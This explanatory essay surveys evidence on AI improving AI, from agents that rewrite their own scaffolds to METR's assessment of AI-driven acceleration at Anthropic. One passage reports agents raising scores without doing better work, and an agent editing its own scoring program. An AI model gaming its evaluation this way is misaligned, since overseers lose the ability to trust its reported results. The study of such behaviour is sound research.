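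Random variation between runs is another difficulty. Karpathy ran the training for the 2.02-hour record seven times with identical settings, and the resulting models scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on the benchmark. Three of the seven fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. A loop that selected changes based on a single run of this kind would often keep changes that scored well only by luck. The agent's version averaged 0.269 over five runs, higher than the best of the earlier seven, so the new record is unlikely to be due to luck.

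Karpathy's agent made changes one after another along a single path. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which uses a version of the same training file, reports that once an agent working this way has tried the obvious settings, it has trouble escaping a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. Karpathy expects future versions to use many agents exploring in parallel.

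Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a group of methods that companies had used for years to tune models automatically. These methods often choose changes at random or by imitating evolution. Karpathy replied that AutoML was far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. If both sides are right, the same loop can run even when the system proposing changes understands nothing, but it finds improvements faster with a language model. Kahn also observes that the agent tunes another, much smaller model rather than itself. The language model inside the agent was unchanged after 700 experiments.

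### A fixed task for successive models

AI companies replace their models every few months, so they can measure how much better each new proposer is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every model it releases. Each version of Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

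If the original code took an hour, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes, the researcher's 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's a little over one minute. Mythos Preview's speedup is 17 times as large as Opus 4's, but the gap is smaller if we count doublings of speed, 5.7 against 1.6. Anthropic warns against relying on the size of the speedup, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was, and says not to expect a similar speedup in real training. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since they all started from the same code.

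The test covers one link of the recursive loop. It shows that newer models are better at finding a certain type of improvement, which is necessary if each turn of the loop is to help the next, but it does not show why they are better. Between the tests, Anthropic's staff improved Claude by every means they had, including more computing power and new data, and they did not use the faster code from the test in the next Claude. To estimate the strength of the loop, a forecaster would also need to know how much of Claude's improvement came from work by earlier versions of Claude.

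### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) comes closer to improving itself. It uses tests instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed before making a change. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. At each step it picks an agent from the archive and has it edit its own code, for example by adding a better tool for viewing files. It then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. The archive includes agents with mediocre scores because one of them may later lead to a better agent.

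The original agent solved 20 per cent of a set of problems from SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from published software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from the scaffold.

Two comparisons help to explain the gains. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents never edited anything. In the other, the system always edited the latest agent and kept no archive. Both versions did worse than the full system. The first comparison matters more for recursive self-improvement because it suggests that agents that became better at programming also became better at improving agents. The evidence comes from a small number of expensive runs. People also designed the method of choosing and archiving agents,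 which no agent could alter and which *Darwin Gödel Machine* excludes from what it calls the agent's own code.

The design also assumes that an agent that programs well will improve itself well, since editing an agent is a programming task. This is plausible but may fail in particular cases, such as when an agent scores well because of a trick that leaves its code hard to develop further. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search by a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that earlier systems usually based each edit on one agent's failure at one task, although the archive held many agents' attempts at the same task. The new system compares those attempts to find out which traits help. In Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, the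 procedure for making modifications is no longer fixed and can itself be modified, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### An eight-day run, and a test of whether it was recursive

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the most informative experiment of this kind in 2026. The researchers work for Weco AI, which develops such agents, so they were testing their own technology. In the inner loop of their system, AIDE², a research agent edits code to raise a score, much as Karpathy's does. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold, and the system keeps the rewrite if the new research agent gets better results.

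Each candidate works on three kinds of task: training models, solving puzzles like those in programming competitions, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. It has a fixed budget in dollars for each task, so it cannot score higher by outspending the others. It receives one set of scores while it works, but the outer loop grades it on data it never receives.

The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, pursues several approaches, whereas the original always worked on its best solution so far. It also gives the language model a short summary of the search instead of repeating the whole history. On some tasks, this made the model's input about 50 times shorter, leaving more of the budget for further attempts.

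The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Suppose that the original agent and the 99 candidates were draws from a pool whose quality never changed. The second draw has one chance in two of being the best so far, the third has one in three, and so on. The expected number of new records is

½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

Srikanth and colleagues got seven in their main run, and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the process builds on its successes or tries many variations and keeps the luckiest. Their tests on other tasks are better evidence. AIDE₈₅ did at least as well as the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. One of them, improving a physics-based weather forecast, was unlike any of the original tasks. So the rewrites were real improvements, but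 not steady ones, since an agent from the middle of the run, AIDE₄₇, did better than AIDE₈₅ on two of the four.

In the main run, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting, using a stronger language model than the candidate research agents had. The research agents got better, but the agent improving them stayed the same, so in Yudkowsky's terms this was weak rather than recursive self-improvement.

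Srikanth and colleagues recognised this and ran what they call an ignition test. They did three runs of 50 rewrites with AIDE₄₇ running the outer loop, and three with the engineers' agent running it. The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the engineers' agent after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the results differed widely between runs, and they say a decisive version would have cost too much. AIDE₄₇ can evidently do the job about as well as an agent that people took two years to build, but nobody yet knows whether AIDE² produces better improvers, which an accelerating loop would require.

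Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gives a reason to expect such loops to slow down. Repeated revision brings diminishing returns as long as the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same. Adding more agents and choosing the best answer reaches the same limit sooner. Rewriting the scaffold might enlarge the set, for instance by adding a tool that makes new kinds of change possible. The limit could then rise for a while, but a fixed model would eventually stop it from rising further. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test the argument but has not run it.

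### Models that train on their own output

A company could also try to change θ without outside help by having a model write its successor's training text. Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on ordinary text, trained a copy on the first model's output, and repeated the process for several generations. The later models made more errors and lost information about rare kinds of text, an effect called model collapse. Keeping a tenth of the original text in every generation made the damage much smaller.

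Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why such a loop has no reason to go upwards. They posted the first version of the paper in January 2026 under another title. Let Q be the probabilities that a model assigns to different texts, and R those of a successor that trains on unlimited text from Q. Language models train by minimising a quantity called log-loss, which here equals

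H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The successor cannot affect H(Q), the unpredictability of the first model's text. D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q and reaches its minimum of zero when they are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

The successor also loses variety when it learns from a limited amount of text. Zenil and colleagues measure variety as the chance that two outputs chosen at random will differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last, this chance falls by a fraction 1/N on average. For a model that gives each of two answers half the time, the chance starts at 0.5. If every successor learns from ten samples, the expected chance falls to 0.45 after one generation and to 0.06 after twenty, when most chains of successors will give the same answer nearly every time. With a thousand samples per generation, it would still be 0.49 after twenty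 generations. Real language models do more than copy frequencies, but this simple case isolates one cause of collapse.

Outside data can prevent the loss, and the amount needed may be small. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes a share of outside data into each generation. If the shares are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the model's original error shrinks to a tenth after nine generations and keeps shrinking towards zero, even though the share of outside data does too. If the shares are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The outcome depends on the total correction over time. This result replaces an earlier, stronger claim that the share has to stay above some fixed minimum.

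The argument supports a more limited claim than the paper's subtitle, which is that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". Zenil and colleagues call their central thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", and they define symbolic model synthesis broadly enough to include any system, neural or not, that builds explicit hypotheses or programs and tests them. They accept that a model can improve on data it generates itself if something independent determines what counts as success. The rules of the game did this in AlphaZero, and a clock and the correctness checks do it in Anthropic's test. The result therefore rules out an explosion by pure imitation, but implies little about the speed of a loop that has a reliable test.

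### The evaluator as the limiting part

Language models have made it easy to propose improvements. In AIDE², grading a candidate took so many more resources than writing it that Srikanth and colleagues used their stronger model only for the writing. Zenil and colleagues expect this pattern to hold generally. The more proposals a system can generate, the more its progress depends on how well and how quickly it can reject the bad ones.

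The evaluator also determines most of the generation time. Karpathy's agent gets a result after five minutes, while AIDE² needed about two hours for each candidate. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes coding agents that spent several weeks on 123 rounds, or several hours a round, trying to get a simulated robot to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. A change to the way a company trains its largest models may take months to test fully. Faster thinking alone would not shorten any of these times. A system could save time by learning to predict the result of a long test from a short one, but it would need long tests to check its predictions.

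Systems sometimes raise their score without doing better work, though Srikanth and colleagues found that their agents did this less often as the run went on, in 55 per cent of one set of tests at the start and 32 per cent at the end. In the same run, an agent called AIDE₈₅ altered its own evaluation by patching a fault that made a scoring program crash on every case if a single case failed. The patch was a real repair, but people had to read the code to establish that, because the outer loop compares only scores, and a repair and a cheat can both raise them.

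Before a program can be scored on a research problem, someone has to devise the score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

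Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse than they are at choosing goals. In the company's view, people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

These judgements are hard to score, since it may take months of further work to learn whether a problem was a good choice. If a company automates only the work it can score, its pace will eventually depend on how quickly people do the rest.

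Zenil and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion would need the evaluator to improve along with everything else. A chess program can use the same rules forever, but a system that moved into new fields would need new tests and would have to help design them. If one family of models supplied the proposals, the tests and the verdicts, a rising score might mean only that the models agreed with one another more. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone picking up its own speaker. People chose what to measure in each of the experiments above, so none of them reached this situation.

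### Where the human mind enters these experiments

Keeping the better of two programs requires no thought, and the proposer does not need to resemble a person. AutoML improves models by random variation, and AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play without using any human games. The gains in these studies can also be measured without comparing them with people's results. AIDE²'s grade rises from 0.703 to 0.778 and Claude's speed-up from 3 to 52, even if we leave out the engineers' grade of 0.749 and the researcher's speed-up of 4. So there is evidence, without any assumption about human minds, that machines can find a series of improvements to programs, including the programs that direct their own work.

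People nevertheless supplied much of what the recent systems used. The language models learned from human writing, which may affect their reasoning as well as their knowledge, and some of their discoveries were human ideas applied in new settings. For example, AIDE₈₅ chooses between approaches with a formula that computer scientists published in 2002. Reusing it was still an improvement, and human engineers also reuse published ideas. But a loop that draws on published ideas could slow down once it has used the best of them, and an eight-day run is too short to show whether this happens.

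People also chose the evaluators, but that does not mean that the machine resembles them. A resemblance would matter only if a forecast relied on it, for example by assuming that a system that speeds up code as well as an expert also shares the expert's sense of which problems matter. Anthropic reports a gap between running experiments and choosing goals, which is a reason to doubt that inference. The ability to judge research may develop later than the ability to carry it out, or in a form people would not recognise. Zenil and colleagues point out that an autonomous machine would not have to copy human scientific institutions such as journals and replication. It would need some other way to detect its own errors.

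## Measurements inside AI companies

An AI company runs a much larger improvement loop than any of these experiments. If AI is speeding up that loop, the evidence should be in the company's records, but companies publish few of these. In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of its records.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a study that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change came from using AI in research, and whether anything would soon slow the improvement. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and staffing, internal surveys, and figures on what it spent running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it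 considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmarks. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's staff also gave a judgement that takes the rest of the evidence into account. Most of those working on the project think that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Members of the team disagreed somewhat, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

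The estimate depends a good deal on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure than the 1.7-fold acceleration Anthropic had reported when it released Haiku 5.5, because METR's estimate included newer models that the public could not use. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. However, the latest part of the trend rests on only a few models from a few months.

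### What "twice as fast" depends on

A confidence interval covers chance variation within one method of analysis, but not the choice of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. An acceleration of 1.1 would be hard to notice, while one of 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress in a single year.

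The estimated acceleration depends on the baseline as much as on the recent scores. Suppose Anthropic's models now gain 20 points a year. That is twice as fast as a baseline of 10 points a year, but only about 1.4 times as fast as a baseline of 14. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to a more normal pace.

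The comparison also depends on the scale, as other claims about growth do. Calling the recent pace double the old one assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. The claim that Anthropic made two years of progress in one depends on the same assumption, because the two periods cover different parts of the scale. Without that assumption, we can say only that the later models are better.

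The benchmarks mostly use tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the scores may have risen faster than the models' ability to do messier work. METR lists this as one reason it may have overstated the acceleration. It adds that it may instead have understated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects outside the tests.

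None of these problems concerns how the models think, since the acceleration comes from comparing later models with earlier ones.

### Finding the cause

METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Further gains get harder to find, and past progress depended on ever more computing power, so an acceleration would probably have required some other input to grow a great deal. The staff first needed to know whether Anthropic had simply increased its training compute faster than before.

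METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR figures for training in many areas, and the growth rate of training compute had not risen in a way that could explain the result. If a company triples its computing power every year and gains 10 index points a year, another tripling would account for another 10 points, but not for 20. METR did not find that computing power had stopped contributing, and Anthropic was still using more of it each year.

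Other causes are harder to exclude. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez says that a wave of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. So the date when scores began to rise faster is not in itself good evidence that AI was responsible.

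METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, a gain of 0.9. If contributions simply add, AI contributed 0.72 of this gain and other causes 0.18, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one. AI assistance thus multiplied the pace by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6.

That figure depends on how Anthropic's research would have gone in 2026 without AI, which nobody observed. The company might have hired more people, run fewer but more carefully planned experiments, or chosen different problems. Taking the tools away for a week would not show what would have happened, because employees who have organised their work around AI would probably be slower at first than if they had never used it. If the estimate relies partly on ruling out other causes, any cause METR missed will make AI's share look larger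 than it is.

A randomized trial could provide better evidence. Anthropic could choose some teams at random to work with an older model for several months, then compare their results with those of the other teams. The test would be imperfect, because teams with the older model would still benefit from the newer one when they used other teams' code and discoveries. A company racing its competitors also has a reason not to slow down some of its researchers.

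This reasoning involves people only as part of the process that METR measured. Measuring how much a new microscope had sped up a biology laboratory would pose the same difficulty.

### Self-reports and lines of code

In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. According to Infobae, METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's speed.

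In May, METR (2026) had criticised similar evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report, objecting to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also found that people have trouble estimating such effects accurately.

Even an accurate answer can mislead if AI speeds up only part of the work. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times faster, the whole project moves only about 1.8 times as fast. A report of a twelvefold speedup in coding could therefore be correct even if the company's overall speed has only roughly doubled.

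People may also mean different things by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under this definition, Anthropic would value having AI as much as having no AI but technical employees who all worked four times as fast, including in meetings, thinking and writing. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. An employee answering a quick poll may be thinking only of tasks where the model helped most.

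Code output can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies a large effect. He finds that if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, a researcher's total output more than doubles in every model he considers.

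To see how such an inference can work, suppose research output is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work, so that both count equally. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If code has a weight of only one third and other work two thirds, output rises by a factor of the cube root of 8, which is 2.

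If every unit of research instead needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, and each had taken half the staff's time, even instant coding could at most double the output of useful code. An eightfold rise in code would mean either that this model was wrong or that much of the new code added little. A reader of Kwa's essay suggested that faster coding lets a team test more ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

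### Assistance, autonomy and bottlenecks

Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people, not by doing research on its own. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", and that METR took this to mean AI could soon make such contributions.

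METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training data, and computing power for training and for experiments. It found no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Whitfill and Wu ask whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion, and METR's finding is only weak evidence that it would not. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more data, and it says it is not confident in its conclusion.

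Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Rodriguez, this included most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely and list the types of evidence it had to leave out, but it accepts that readers must rely on its judgement more than they should.

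Reading the missing pages might not settle the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's progress. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development, according to Rodriguez. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes an August 2026 risk report in which the company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for the models,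 according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thinks they may plausibly have crossed the threshold already, and that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating.

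The pace of work can double without AI having doubled it, because part of the gain may have other causes. On METR's central figures, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. If the pace had tripled and AI again accounted for 80 per cent of the gain, the pace without AI would have been 1.4 times the earlier pace, and AI would have multiplied it by about 2.1. If the pace had risen only 1.3-fold, the multiplier would be about 1.2. METR's range therefore includes multipliers above and below 2, even before we allow for doubts about the 80 per cent.

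On the day METR published its conclusions, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. The company gave a short answer sooner, on 10 November, in documents for its planned stock-market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

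A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The determination is therefore partly a forecast. It shows that Anthropic expects AI to double its pace, but is weaker evidence that AI has already done so.

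### How much of the research AI does

Companies have also tried to measure how much of the work AI does, rather than how fast it goes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. If newer versions of Claude give the same work higher ratings, the index could rise without any change in how much of the research Claude leads.

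Claude's share of the work also differs from the speedup it produces. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, the company would finish in 74 per cent of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the time they save checking Claude's results.

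OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. It next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express.

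Both measures compare AI with people. Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading research, which people have done until now, and OpenAI's depends on how long a task takes a person. An AI system might not fit either measure if it changed how research was organised, for example by running thousands of crude experiments that no person would think worth leading. The time between successive models, or the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, would measure the effect of such a system without comparing it to an employee.

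### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Six weeks before METR published, the technologist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the evidence did not point to one. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He cautions that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that the field needs better data.

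Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's finding weakens that part of his case. Using scores he could not have seen, METR found a sign of acceleration and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

It does not directly test his estimate of the loop's strength. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs, but Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period METR studied. If that growth stopped, progress could still slow down.

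A rough calculation suggests how much METR's figures might change the estimate. Suppose AI went from making no difference to multiplying research effort by 1.6 while the index rose 16 points, the gap Cunningham and colleagues used in their own estimate. Each point would then correspond to about 3 per cent more effort. Their thresholds for a self-sustaining loop were about 7 and 15 per cent per point, so the loop would have to be two to five times stronger. This assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort. If doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, AI must have multiplied effort by more than 1.6, and the loop is closer to the threshold. The result is somewhat more favourable to an explosion than Naam's, but the inputs are too uncertain to show that he was wrong.

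### Why a doubling does not fix what comes next

Several growth curves fit the same doubling, which is Ord's point about measurements over a limited range. Suppose an index that used to rise 10 points a year has just risen 20. If AI has already sped up all the tasks it can, the index may keep rising by 20 points a year. If every new model speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, the index might rise 40 points next year and 80 the year after. If the problems get harder faster than the models improve, it might rise 16 points and then 13.

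The doubling could also be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI did half of the work in no time and left the rest unchanged, the pace would double and then stop rising. The pace could rise well beyond a doubling if AI began to take over the other half too. METR's evidence on autonomous work is therefore more informative about the future than the 1.9 figure, but it was among the less definite parts of the assessment.

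Extending Anthropic's automation index has the same problem. The index was 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those points reaches 76 per cent in August 2027 and 100 per cent in early 2028. A curve that multiplies by 26 every six months reaches 100 per cent by the middle of November 2026. That curve would have had Claude leading about three-quarters of the work by the end of October, which is hard to reconcile with METR's account of staff using AI mainly as an assistant. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, quoted by Mowshowitz, falls between these two. He projects that Claude will lead research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. All these projections assume that the later parts of research will be as easy to hand over as the earlier ones.

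Forecasts can also be too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their reasoning may still have been sound, since METR had said that a large acceleration would require some input other than computing power to grow a great deal, and AI labour may have been that input. If so, they would have misjudged how quickly companies could put AI to use, and correcting that error did not require a theory of how the models think.

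## Comparisons of language models with human thinkers

A company can measure the pace of its research without knowing how its models think. It is harder to predict which tasks will be difficult for the next model or how it will behave, and people often try to do so by asking what a person would do. Because the language models in today's improvement loops learned from human writing, the obvious objection that a neural network is nothing like a brain also rests on an assumption, which researchers have begun to test.

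A machine can resemble people in what it outputs, which tasks are hard for it, or how it produces its output, and one kind of similarity does not guarantee another. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both give 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. But only the child makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer, and the two reach the answer in different ways.

### Predicting people's choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues built a model called Centaur to match human output as closely as possible. They further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Pirolli reports in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur then predicted people's choices better than every specialised model psychologists had made for a single task. Binz and colleagues at first called Centaur a unified model of human cognition, but toned down the claim when they published.

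Pirolli argues that Centaur is heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur may predict that someone will take a gamble because its training data contained many similar choices, even if nothing inside it corresponds to weighing the odds.

Another critique, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), examines Centaur's results on the two-step task, in which people make two choices in a row to win a reward. Some people work out where each first choice usually leads, while others repeat whatever won the reward last time. Centaur's prediction score is roughly equivalent to assigning a 60 per cent probability to each choice people made, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two options. When Centaur performed the task itself, it also reproduced the mix of strategies found among people, which is a closer similarity than predicting single choices but still a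 similarity in output.

Researchers trained Centaur to match people, including their mistakes. A company that wants a model to improve its training code has no reason to reward human mistakes. Centaur therefore shows how closely a language model can imitate people when researchers aim for that, and a model trained for another purpose may resemble people much less.

### Tasks that take people longer

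METR's time horizon uses human working time as a measure of difficulty. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, which ranged from picking out a type of file in a few seconds to projects lasting many hours. They timed skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such times.

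Each AI system attempted each task about eight times. METR then fitted a curve that relates success to human time:

ln (p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where:

- p is the system's chance of completing the task
- t is the time the task takes a person
- h is the system's time horizon, the task length at which p is 50 per cent
- β is how strongly success depends on task length.

On these tasks, β averages about 0.6. At that value, a system with a one-hour time horizon would complete 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

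The curve is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. In METR's original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the systems' average success rates. This is good evidence that human time tracks difficulty for machines, at least for software tasks, but it doesn't show that the machines work as people do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that longer tasks may be harder because they have more steps, and every step has to go right. Any system that makes fatal mistakes at random, even rarely, will fail more often as the number of steps grows, whether or not it thinks like a person.

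The explanation also fits a case where the relationship does not hold. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes, and still managed 67 per cent for videos between half an hour and an hour long. Answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps, and a person can skip through the video. But step counts don't explain everything. On a set of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant link between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the work involved, and the success of OpenAI's o1.

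### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of this relationship and found that average difficulty for AI systems was nearly constant across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

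METR (2026) had written in March that letting a task's difficulty for language models differ from the time humans take to do it seemed relatively unlikely to move its estimates outside their margins of error. Nguyen and Fithian found that this did move the estimates outside those margins for some systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their curves also made better predictions for tasks they had left out of the fitting.

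METR's chart may depend less on human completion times than it appears to. Researchers can estimate task difficulty and system ability together from the record of which systems completed which tasks, much as examiners do with students and questions. Nguyen and Fithian's model produces ability scores of this kind, and after rescaling they are almost identical to METR's original estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also used human times to fit the model, but a simpler version can estimate task difficulty from machine results alone. A forecaster could therefore drop the human times and still find steady growth in ability, but would lose the conversion into hours of human work, which many forecasts of automated research use.

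That translation also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of real problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents performed as well as METR would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than it would expect from the staff's times. A company that used the contractors' times to judge whether a model could replace its own engineers would overestimate the model.

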